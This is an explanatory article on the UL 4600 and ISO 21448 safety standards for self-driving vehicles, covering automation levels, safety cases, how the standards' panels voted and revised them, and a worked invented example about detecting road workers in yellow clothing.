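# UL 4600 and ISO 21448: self-driving safety standards written before safety practice had settled

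## Self-driving safety before the standards

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are voluntary safety standards for vehicles that drive themselves, wholly or in part. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety-standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO 21448 as a provisional text in January 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Both address how a developer can show that such a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Their drafters started unusually early, while the companies building the vehicles still disagreed about how to build and test them. Most of the vocabulary needed to understand the standards comes from two older documents, a classification of driving automation and a standard for faults in car electronics.

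### When nobody is driving

The usual classification of driving automation is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014. The document defines six levels by how a person and a machine divide the work of driving.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
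|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most a warning or a moment of emergency braking | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | The driver, who must watch the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steering and speed | The driver, who must watch the road |
| 3 | Conditional automation | All the driving, within set conditions | A person who may stop watching but must respond to an alert |
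| 4 | High automation | All the driving, within set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full automation | All the driving, wherever a typical human driver could manage | The system |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for safety, because a person no longer has to be ready to take over. SAE International illustrates the difference with a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver feels the car drift and corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system has to detect the drift, correct it and keep driving with the fault until it reaches a "minimal risk condition", which might mean parking on the shoulder.

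The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to the role it designed the system to play. The level does not indicate how well the system performs that role or how hard the role is. Driverless airport shuttles, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers. A proper description also includes the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. In one of SAE International's examples, a truck carries parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away, by day, along prescribed roads.

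Somebody has to keep the vehicle inside those limits. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor, point out that safety engineers have often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Without an operator, the vehicle has to refuse trips outside its domain. It also has to respond acceptably when conditions unexpectedly move outside that domain, as in a snowstorm.

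Automated vehicles can create risk by stopping when they are confused or surprised. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020) reports that they most often responded this way, and that more than half of their reported crashes in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision. Koopman and Widen give the example of robotaxis that froze in San Francisco and got in the way of emergency crews, which put people at risk even without a crash.

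### Faults, and systems that work as built

Before 2019 the main safety standard for car electronics was ISO 26262, which remains in force alongside the newer ones. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug that sends the wrong command to the brakes. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how likely the dangerous situation is to arise) and controllability (how easily someone could still avoid the harm). They then use a table to convert the three ratings into an integrity level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2020).

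The standard defines controllability through "the timely reactions of the driver", so there is nothing to rate when a vehicle has no driver. This problem is still open. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers cannot apply the rating directly at Levels 4 and 5. It proposes two other measures, the probability that the vehicle's own backup system brings it to a safe state in time and how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, and have to use the standard.

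Fixing the ratings would still leave the larger gap. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 rests on the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. That is a fair assumption for an airbag, because engineers can write down when it should fire, but a much less reasonable one for a system that has to interpret what is happening on a street.

Clause 5.3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the provisional text of ISO 21448, gives a good example. Some roads have a picture of a child on the surface, drawn as an optical illusion so that approaching drivers see a child running out and slow down. The picture can also fool a camera-based vision system into detecting a child, making the car brake hard, perhaps with another car close behind.

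Nothing in that car has broken. The camera delivers a sharp image and the software runs as its developers built it. A search for failed parts and coding errors would find nothing to repair, even if one called the braking "unintended" to try to fit the case under ISO 26262. A different design would help. ISO suggests adding radar or analysing optical flow, which is the way points in the image move as the car approaches. The points on a flat picture move differently from those on a standing child. Even then, a detector tuned to dismiss painted children may also become more likely to dismiss a real one.

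ISO calls the missing property safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, including risk from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. ISO treats SOTIF and functional safety as complementary, so a developer needs both. The 2019 text was mainly for Levels 1 and 2, where a driver could still correct the system, for example by accelerating when the car braked for a painting. ISO allowed its use for higher levels but warned that "additional measures might be necessary", and did not specify them.

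### What a standard can require

Safety standards come in two broad kinds. Prescriptive standards, such as the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, fix the design, the test or the threshold. Koopman and Widen describe the federal standards as specific tests for specific safety features. The standards bind manufacturers by law, but Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar note that they do not address automated driving systems.

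A goal-based standard specifies what a developer must show but not how. UL 4600 is a clearer example than ISO 21448. Under UL 4600, a developer may claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer must support that claim with at least the rate at which the system misses real objects and the rate at which it reports objects that are not there. The developer must also justify how low these rates need to be. The law firm BLG (2020) found that UL 4600 does not set pass/fail criteria for safety, define an acceptable level of risk or prescribe a technology. ISO 21448 is also goal-based in that only the objectives stated in the 2019 text are binding on anyone who claims to comply. A company can make that claim by listing the objectives and arguing that it has met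 them.

In UL 4600, that argument takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition comes from a British defence standard. A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough at night, with test results as evidence. The argument would also have to explain why results from the test streets should hold for the streets where the car will carry passengers, which is usually the difficult part.

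Under a goal-based standard, two readers of the same safety case may well disagree, whereas two laboratories running the same crash test should get the same result. UL 4600 even lets the developer decide what "safe" means for its own vehicle, though it limits this freedom with long lists of hazards to consider. But writing a good prescriptive test requires knowing which test tracks safety on the road.

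Both documents are also voluntary consensus standards. A committee of interested parties approved each of them under rules that require broad agreement, though not unanimity. Following them does not give a company legal immunity, and the British edition of the 2019 ISO text carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A voluntary standard can still matter legally, for example when a law or a contract requires it, or when a court asks what a careful developer would have done. BLG thought UL 4600 was "essentially a standard of care" in this last sense, but considered the consequences of non-compliance an open question.

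Developers in the United States faced few other requirements at the time. The federal road-safety agency asked them for a voluntary safety report. Mcity (2020), the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, noted that only a few companies had submitted one, and that companies needed no independent safety check before they began testing on public roads.

### Practice in 2018 and 2019

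Companies had not converged on a design. *The New AV Challenge* (2018), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, described them as pursuing "different strategies and technologies". The best-known split was over sensors. Waymo built its cars around lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relied mainly on cameras and did not use lidar. A standard that required lidar would have ruled out Tesla's approach before anyone knew which was better.

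They had not agreed on what to measure, either. In 2017 Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND for a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) reported that no standard definition of safety existed for them. Companies published numbers, but these were hard to compare, as RAND's commentary explains. Firms announced how many miles they had driven without disclosing the weather, the traffic or the time of day. California made them report disengagements, the occasions when a human driver had to take control, but the counts depended on how nervous the drivers were and what instructions each company gave them, as well as on how good the car was.

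Crashes are too rare for counting them to be a practical way to show that a self-driving car is safe. An article from the University of York uses a human benchmark of one collision every 3.85 million km, taken from German statistics. If collisions happen at random, a car exactly as good as that benchmark has a probability of e^(−d/3.85) of covering d million km without one. To bring that probability below 5%, and so claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as good as the benchmark, d has to be about three times 3.85. The article gives the distance as 11.6 million km without a collision, and the count restarts from zero after any change to the software. Deaths are much rarer, so the distances needed are far longer. In July 2019, VentureBeat cited a RAND estimate of 11 billion miles. The dozens of companies testing in California had together driven about 2 million miles in the previous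 year, a pace at which 11 billion miles would take 5,500 years.

So developers and researchers proposed different substitutes. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggested counting traffic violations and measuring "roadmanship", roughly how well a car fits in with the traffic around it. In January 2019 Mcity proposed a three-part closed-track test covering common risky situations, basic driving competence and rare cases. While preparing a workshop on the subject, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called the available methods "initial, candidate" ones. All of this happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

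Several groups then tried to define safety guidelines at the same time. Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* reported three announcements in one week of July 2019. Eleven companies, including BMW, Intel, Volkswagen and Baidu, published a paper of about 150 pages on how to develop and test a safe automated vehicle. Nvidia, a rival of Intel, announced that it would lead a group of European suppliers working on assessment methods. Koopman described the draft of UL 4600 in a blog post. Axios remarked that each group had an interest in seeing its own technology or approach become the industry standard. VentureBeat noted that Waymo, which by then had more than 1,000 riders and over 600 cars, had not taken part in the eleven-company paper, and neither had Cruise, Tesla or Aurora.

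In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) wrote that there were "no development standards or a state of the art" for automated driving systems. They found that existing standards did not solve the problem of assuring the safety of artificial intelligence. With nothing better available, they extended the provisional ISO text to Levels 3 and 4 themselves. They also stated that their paper was not a standard, and each of the eleven companies behind it reserved the right to keep using whatever processes it chose.

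Normally, practitioners try things, most of them settle on what works, and a committee then writes it down as a standard. SAE International made that a drafting rule for its automation levels, which were to be "consistent with current industry practice". ISO 21448 instead addressed systems without settled methods. Its 2019 scope clause leaves out airbags, stability control and other existing systems for which engineers already had well-trusted methods. For the remaining systems, a committee could either pick one of the rival methods and risk locking in a bad one, or specify what every developer has to show and leave open how. UL 4600 and ISO 21448 mostly took the second course, which raises the question of what such a document records when the people who approved it did not yet agree on the sensors, the tests or the meaning of "safe".

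## Who wrote the two standards, and how they were revised

UL 4600 grew out of a talk on the state of self-driving development that Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, gave at a UL event on 26 April 2018. Uber's test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe the month before. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince, who managed standards programmes at UL, began talking to Wagner after the talk about writing a standard. She knew from the start that people would assume it dictated parts and designs.

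UL and Edge Case Research wrote the draft of UL 4600 together. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-founder of Edge Case Research, was the lead technical contributor. By 28 March 2019 a draft existed and UL was still assembling a panel to revise it, as Underwriters Laboratories' *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) announced. The drafters had therefore chosen the standard's form, a safety case checked against lists of hazards, before the panel began work. They explained this choice to other safety engineers the same year in *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019).

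UL then took the draft to stakeholders in Tokyo and Geneva, and released a version for review in October 2019. The text for the vote, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), is dated 13 December 2019, and Koopman later posted it online with UL's permission. Its catalogue entry describes the vast majority of it as identical to the first edition, so any influence the panel had on the wording must have come mostly before the final ballot. UL published the 281-page standard on 1 April 2020, about a year after the draft first appeared.

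### Who voted on UL 4600

The panel had 31 members and approved the text after UL had received hundreds of comments. According to Mobility Engineering, the organisations represented included the developers Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, the carmaker Nissan, the chipmaker Intel, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and the consumer group Center for Auto Safety. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced that the panel had "achieved consensus" but did not give the vote count.

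In early 2023 Prince, by then the panel's chair, said on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *UL 4600* that the panel had about 30 voters, plus more than 200 stakeholders who could comment but not vote. One of the podcast's hosts was also a panel member. UL sorts the voters into interest groups by who employs or sponsors them. The table below combines the group definitions in UL Standards & Engagement's *ULSE Inc. ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), the current rulebook of the organisation that now issues UL's standards, with members that Prince or Mobility Engineering mentioned.

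| Interest group | Whom UL places in it | Examples from the UL 4600 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Makers of the products covered | Aurora and other developers of driving software |
| Supply chain | Makers of components, distributors | Lidar makers, Bosch |
| Testing and standards organisations | Test laboratories, delegates of foreign standards bodies | Delegates from Korea, China and Singapore |
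| Regulators | State and local authorities that enforce rules | Pennsylvania Department of Transportation |
| Government | National agencies | US Department of Transportation, Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Consumers | Consumer organisations, individual buyers | Center for Auto Safety |
| Commercial users | Organisations that use the product in their business | Some members, whom Prince did not name |
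| General interest | Academics, consultants with varied clients | Several universities |

Neither Prince nor UL's 2020 announcement gave the number of seats in each group.

Prince said in the interview that Waymo was not a member of the panel, and could not recall who was on the longer list of non-voting stakeholders. Cruise and Tesla may have stayed away too. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting for Edge Case Research, listed thirteen companies as supporters of UL 4600, and Waymo, Cruise and Tesla were not among them. Later in 2020, Waymo described UL 4600 as "a suggested standard" in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), although UL had already published it. Waymo may have preferred its own methods without opposing the panel's work. But it was already carrying passengers, so the panel agreed on UL 4600 without one of the most experienced companies.

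### What counted as agreement

UL 4600 is an American National Standard, so UL had to follow the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI (2025) requires that anyone with a direct and material interest can take part, and that no single interest, person or organisation dominates. Its historical criterion is that no interest group has more than a third of the seats for safety standards, or more than half for other standards.

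UL's own rules are looser than that criterion. They cap each group at half and commit UL to aim for a third "whenever possible". If UL tries to recruit a more balanced panel and fails, it documents the effort and the panel carries on. (These are the rules of 2025, and the 2020 version may have differed in detail.)

The difference between limiting a group to a third of the seats and limiting it to half matters because of how UL counts votes. A proposal passes if a majority of the panel returns a ballot and at least two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, are in favour. If all 31 members vote yes or no, a proposal needs 21 votes. A group at the one-third limit has 10 seats and cannot block a proposal alone, because the other 21 members can still pass it, whereas a group at the one-half limit has 15 seats and can block any proposal.

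Developers and their suppliers also count as separate groups. With 10 seats each, they would have 20 votes together, one fewer than they would need to pass a text if everyone else objected. This is a fairly good argument for the one-third target, but it is also a reason not to read too much into the target, because the two groups share many interests.

If turnout is low, about a third of the panel could in principle approve a standard. Sixteen returned ballots are a majority of 31, and 11 votes in favour are more than two-thirds of 16. ANSI gives the same formula as an example, so UL's rule is not unusual.

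The rules partly make up for the low threshold by requiring answers to objections. A member who votes no must give technical reasons, and UL must try to resolve the objection. If it can't, it sends the objection back to the whole panel, whose members may change their votes. The objector can also appeal. "Consensus" here means that a large majority of those voting agreed and that the others received a reply.

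Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that standards bodies have no generally accepted definition of balance and sometimes apply the idea in dramatically different ways.

### How ISO got there

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and each has one vote on a draft international standard. ISO 21448 belongs to a subcommittee on vehicle electronics, ISO/TC 22/SC 32, which has a Japanese secretariat. DIN's *Road vehicles* lists the working group responsible for the text as WG 8, "Functional safety", and names the German committee that follows its work.

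Experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standard. In the car committees, many of them are engineers at manufacturers and suppliers, who know the systems and will also have to work to the standard. A UL ballot identifies each voter's interest group, but in an ISO ballot, carmakers, regulators and consumer groups have to settle their differences inside each country's committee, and the international count shows only how each country voted.

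UL 4600 is also international. UL counts members and stakeholders from more than 25 countries, but a foreign delegate has one vote among the others and does not bind their country.

Before publishing a full standard, ISO issued ISO/PAS 21448 in January 2019. This was a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document for needs too urgent for the usual process. Under the directives ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, a PAS needs only a simple majority of the committee members who vote, while a full standard needs two-thirds of them and no more than a quarter of all national votes against it. A PAS is valid for three years. ISO can extend it once, for up to three more years, and must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

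That arrangement suits an immature field quite well. Countries that would have fought over a permanent text can accept a temporary one because they know roughly when they will get another chance to change it. Meanwhile, engineers can try the text on real projects. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, published by eleven companies six months after the PAS appeared, already extended it to Levels 3 and 4. The committee could learn from such attempts which parts needed more work. The drawback is that a company that organises its engineering around a PAS may have to reorganise it a few years later. ISO used the same form again in 2024 for ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

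The national bodies voted on a draft of the full standard between 20 January and 14 April 2021. ISO published it as ISO 21448 on 30 June 2022, almost three and a half years after the PAS, and began withdrawing the PAS the same day.

UL's current rules also allow a provisional standard, but only when no alternative method is in use and an emergency or other special circumstance requires a document quickly. UL issued UL 4600 as a full standard and relied on frequent revisions to correct it.

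### The editions compared

| Date | Document | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ISO/PAS 21448 | Provisional text, mainly for Levels 1 and 2 |
| April 2020 | UL 4600, first edition | Vehicles with no human supervision |
| March 2022 | UL 4600, second edition | Revised requirements on safety cases, assessment, sensors and object tracking |
| June 2022 | ISO 21448, first edition | Levels 1 to 5, with a clause on vehicles in operation |
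| March 2023 | UL 4600, third edition | Self-driving trucks |

The ISO text changed the most, growing from 54 pages to 181. ISO says the 2022 standard applies to Levels 1 to 5. The standard now also covers remote operation where a distant operator or a back office could create a hazard by affecting the vehicle's decisions.

The 2022 standard also has a clause on the operation phase, which lists topics for observation and sets out a process for evaluating and resolving problems. The wider scope makes this clause hard to avoid, because a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to notice a misread road marking and compensate until the maker fixes the system.

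ISO also changed its summary of the document, from "guidance" on design and testing in 2019 to "a general argument framework and guidance" in 2022. The newer wording is closer to the idea behind UL 4600.

ISO kept the scope clause's exclusion of airbags and other systems with well-trusted methods. The full standard is therefore still for functions whose methods have not settled, even though the document is no longer provisional.

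UL 4600 changed in smaller steps. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* mentions revisions to hazard logs, to the rules for getting in and out of the vehicle, and to the distinction between external and independent assessment. The panel also replaced the term "self-audit" with "self-assessment". The last two changes suggest that readers had trouble with the fairly basic question of who should check the safety case and how.

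In the autumn of 2020, UL set up a separate panel to write a standard for heavy trucks, UL 4600-2. Its members concluded that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need their own standard, so UL merged the two panels and added truck examples to the third edition of UL 4600. The goal-based approach deserves some credit for this, since a set of crash tests written for cars would probably have been harder to apply to a 40-ton truck. The third edition also covers vehicles that drive as a team, such as platoons, and adds material on what happens after a crash.

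UL 4600 grades the items in its lists from mandatory down to recommended. Prince said that the panel had moved some items up, after deciding that a hazard was worse than it had first thought, and a few down. These changes are hard to see in a list of revisions. The grades are the judgements most likely to be wrong in a standard written early, because they depend on experience that nobody had in 2019.

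UL maintains UL 4600 continuously, so anyone can propose a change to any part at any time. UL no longer issues formal interpretations, so a reader who finds a requirement unclear has to propose a revision. The lack of formal interpretations is a real gap for a goal-based standard, which leaves so much to its readers' judgement.

UL 4600 is under continuous maintenance, and in 2020 UL expected to update it about once a year. The second edition took two years and the third took one more. The pace then slowed, and in 2026, as driverless trucks were starting to operate on public roads, UL Standards & Engagement was still referring manufacturers to the 2023 update. The panel had meanwhile grown to nearly 40 voters. UL's rules call for best efforts to revise or reaffirm a standard within five years, which for the third edition means by March 2028.

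ISO is also revising its standard. It began work on a second edition on 14 October 2025 and marked the 2022 edition "to be revised". On 3 July 2026 the second edition moved to the working-draft stage, when experts are still writing the text and national bodies have not yet voted on a draft standard. For the 2022 edition, ISO took 17 months from the opening of that vote to publication. If the next vote opened at the start of 2027, the same pace would lead to publication in mid-2028. So far the stated scope is the same as in 2022.

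### The objection that it was too early

Writing a standard so early risked locking in a bad method, which a lawyer could then use against a company that had found a better one. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, on his blog Safe Autonomy, responds to this common objection. It says UL 4600 does not lock in any technology because it is about whether the explanation of a vehicle's safety is credible. Companies may also skip topics that do not apply to their vehicle and add others that do.

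Prince gave a more practical reason. Companies were using different technologies in different places, and she doubted that a committee could have produced a conventional, prescriptive standard in five years. If she was right, without an early goal-based standard there would have been none during years when companies were already testing on public roads.

These replies are good on sensors and software but weaker on method. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that developers were free in how they made a vehicle safe but not "in how you describe that it's safe". So UL 4600 does lock in the safety case, which leaves the question of whether that method was mature enough in 2020.

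UL 4600 codified the safety case, a practice that was long established in other industries and that a minority of self-driving companies had begun to adopt. Koopman's example from another industry was the infusion pump, a medical device for which a similar standard makes sure that engineers do not overlook a known hazard. Among self-driving developers, Uber published a safety case framework in July 2019, nine months before UL 4600 came out, and its head of safety, Nat Beuse, joined the UL 4600 panel early.

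Makers of infusion pumps had decades of accidents to learn from, but nobody had a comparable record for driverless cars when UL 4600's hazard lists were written. An out-of-date list can do harm even if every item on it is correct, because engineers who treat it as complete may miss hazards it omits. On this point, the defence of UL 4600 depends on revision. Koopman acknowledged this, saying he expected updates "every year or two as the industry matures". New editions followed in 2022 and 2023, but none has appeared since.

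More frequent updates would have meant more work for companies, since each one can force them to rework their safety cases. Koopman's panel therefore allowed developers to claim conformance with an older edition during a reasonable transition period. But the aim of keeping the lists current still conflicts with the aim of keeping the standard unchanged long enough for companies to meet it.

ISO responded to the same worry by issuing a provisional text first and covering Levels 1 and 2 before the rest. This approach was more cautious but slower. From January 2019 to June 2022, the document ISO offered developers of driverless cars was mainly about driver assistance. UL 4600 was available for more than two of those years.

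### Why not extend ISO 26262?

Some engineers would have preferred to adapt ISO 26262, the existing standard for malfunctions, because car companies and their suppliers already used it and another standard would mean more documents to buy, learn and reconcile. When UL 4600 came out, Jack Pokrzywa, a standards director at SAE International, said that committees in different regions had to harmonise their work "to avoid confusion and duplication of efforts". SAE and UL agreed to cooperate, and Prince became a liaison to SAE's committee on automated driving.

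Koopman replied that UL 4600 does not replace any other standard. He described it as a framework into which other standards fit, and expected most teams to use ISO 26262 or a military equivalent within it. UL 4600 allows, but does not require, a developer to use its ISO 26262 results in the safety case as evidence that faults are under control. The developer then has to argue separately about everything else.

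ISO's decision to write a separate standard is better evidence that adapting ISO 26262 would not have been enough. The working group responsible for ISO 21448 is the one on functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, so it was as well placed as any group of experts to extend the older standard to cover a camera that mistakes a painting for a child. Instead, the scope of ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. This separation makes more work for engineers when a dangerous stop has several causes, such as a slightly degraded sensor and a detector that was never good at dusk, because they have to work out which document applies to each cause.

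### The lead drafter's business

The drafting of UL 4600 also involved a conflict of interest. Edge Case Research sold tools and services for testing self-driving vehicles and validating their safety, as The Robot Report noted when the standard came out. A standard that calls for extensive evidence benefits a company that helps developers collect it. Six months after publication, Fratrik and Nneji gave a talk on the company's behalf to a partnership on safety in automated mines. They said on their second slide that developers "need products to collect evidence" for a safety case, and most of the following slides explained UL 4600.

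Koopman's list of questions covers financial interests, but mainly UL's. The nonprofit that issues the standard does not sell assessments. A separate, for-profit UL company does, and it had a seat on the panel, but developers can appoint an independent assessor from among their own employees instead of hiring an outside firm. This suggests that the drafters were not writing the standard to sell assessments, since they would then have been unlikely to let customers do the assessing themselves. It is a weaker reason to rule out an interest in selling tools for collecting evidence, which a developer may need whoever does the assessing.

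The voting rules provide some protection, though less than they seem to. Koopman had one vote out of 31, and UL's current rules make a consultant abstain on any issue for which a client has hired that consultant as an advocate. But Koopman's influence came mostly from writing the draft, which existed before the panel did. ANSI's definition of dominance can include this kind of influence because it covers leadership as well as numbers, but ANSI tests for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing.

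UL probably could not have avoided the problem altogether. Few people in 2018 understood both safety cases and self-driving software, and most of them earned their living from one or the other. A draft by the developers would have been biased towards requiring less. The conflict probably made UL 4600 longer and more demanding than a developers' draft would have been. It does not seem to have tied the standard to any product, since a company can comply using tools it wrote itself. Uber praised the standard in UL's announcement, even though it would have had to pay for the evidence. However, Uber had already published a safety case framework and had less to change than most companies.

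## UL 4600: a safety case checked against lists of hazards

When the first edition of UL 4600 came out, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case." A developer using the standard writes a safety case, checks it against the standard's lists for omissions, has people outside the development team assess it, and keeps correcting it while the vehicles are in service.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

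A safety case has a broad claim at the top. Uber's, according to its head of safety, was that its vehicles were sufficiently safe to be on public roads. No single test could support a claim that broad, so engineers split it into narrower claims, and split those again, until evidence from a test, an analysis or an inspection can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the narrower claims, if true, make the broader one credible. This reasoning is inductive, so even a good safety case makes its top claim likely without proving it. Fratrik and Nneji rephrased claims, arguments and evidence as three questions: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?"

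The claims have to cover more than the car. In the scope section of the third edition, UL (2023) uses "item" for whatever the developer is assessing, because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes as well as the vehicle. If a robotaxi relies on a map service to learn about closed lanes, that service is part of the item.

### Prompt elements and their grades

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 cover the content of the safety case, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. (Three of the four authors work for Volkswagen companies.) Each numbered clause in these chapters states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements, which are the hazards, conditions and practices that a developer should consider when meeting it.

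Clause 6.5.1, for example, covers methods of reducing risk. One of its prompt elements, 6.5.1.3, advises developers to use early-warning measurements to estimate the remaining risk, and later to compare the estimates with what happened on the road. Other prompt elements are much more specific. Mobility Engineering mentions one about lightning striking a moving vehicle and another about black tyre treads on freshly laid black asphalt.

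Each prompt element has a grade, which determines how freely a developer may leave it out.

| Grade | When a developer may leave the item out |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Never |
| Required | Only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, as with an item about lidar for a car without lidar, and with an explanation |
| Highly recommended | If the developer records a reason |
| Recommended | Freely |

Prompt element 6.5.1.3 is highly recommended, so a developer can skip it but must record why, and an assessor can dispute the reason. The grades probably also helped the panel agree, because a member who considered an item essential and another who considered it a waste of time could both accept "highly recommended".

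A developer can address an item without making the vehicle able to cope with it. For example, UL says a developer can exclude snow from the operational design domain (ODD). But snow that wasn't forecast may still fall during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane. It also has to show, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in the city where the car operates for the occasional stopped car to be an acceptable risk.

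The lists also contain pitfalls, which Ratiu and colleagues count as a fifth type of prompt element. A pitfall describes a mistake developers tend to make when arguing a point, and the safety case should show that this developer has avoided it. Pitfalls therefore mainly test the developer's reasoning, while items such as lightning test whether the developer has thought of enough things that could happen to the car.

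### A claim about road workers

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on city streets at up to 50 km/h, and one claim in its safety case is that the cars detect road workers early enough to avoid hitting them. (The company and all the numbers in this example are invented.)

The company has to express "early enough" as a distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6), or about 23 metres. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 35 metres. The company adds a margin and requires detection at 40 metres.

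It then splits the claim into narrower ones and collects evidence for each.

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors pick up a person at 40 metres by day, at night and in rain | Track measurements with dummies, some crouching or half hidden by a barrier |
| The detector recognises that person as a person | Results on recordings that the engineers kept out of training |
| Those recordings resemble the streets where the cars will drive | A survey of the streets, including road works |
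| The car slows down and gives way after detecting a worker | Simulation and closed-track runs |
| The car also avoids solid objects that it cannot identify | Track runs with the person detector switched off |

Excluding road works from the ODD would save the company less effort than it might expect. In UL's own example, a developer that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings also has to argue that its system will quickly identify paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing. Our robotaxi company would likewise have to show that its cars recognise road works in time to stay out of them. If a crew arrived only ten minutes ago, the workers may be the best clue that a street has road works.

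### The people in yellow

The company's detector is a learned component, trained on examples. The engineers test it on recordings of 10,000 pedestrians, and it finds 9,920 (99.2%) at the required distance. They enter this figure as evidence that the detector recognises people.

The pitfall is relying on the average. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians wore bright yellow safety clothing, and that the detector missed 40 of them and 40 of the other 9,900. The detection rate is then 99.6% for people in ordinary clothes but 60% for people in yellow. Almost everyone at a road works site wears yellow or something like it, so for the claim about road workers, 60% is a much better estimate than the average.

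A less representative set of recordings would have produced a higher average score. If the engineers had avoided road works while recording, and only 10 of the 10,000 people had worn yellow, the same detector would have scored about 99.6% overall. The company would then have had less reason to look for the problem.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman reports that his team found this failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones. He suggests that if nobody in the training data wears a yellow raincoat, a system may learn that anything yellow is a road sign. Koopman and Widen point out that such a system might fail to recognise a worker directing traffic, or might not recognise the worker as a person at all.

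To repair the argument, the company has to record people at road works, retrain the detector, and report the results for people in yellow separately. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 99% of people in yellow, the company would need it to find 299 in a row without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. These have to be 299 different people in reasonably different situations, since a thousand video frames of one worker would count for little more than one.

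The company can split its results this way only because somebody has already thought of yellow clothing. It will not test separately for a group nobody has thought of, such as workers in white overalls carrying a long pipe. UL 4600 therefore adds a way to find errors after the cars are in service.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, which the developer ties to a claim in the safety case. In the first edition, UL defined SPIs more loosely, as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, objected that people were tempted to include measurements such as how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. They proposed the narrower definition, which the panel has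 since added to the standard.

Under this definition, a breach of the threshold means that the claim is false. Koopman and Kane describe a breach as learning that you "thought you had everything covered" but did not. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects is not an SPI by itself, because that rate may be harmless in a car with two other sensors and dangerous in a car without them. The developer has to derive the threshold from what the safety case requires.

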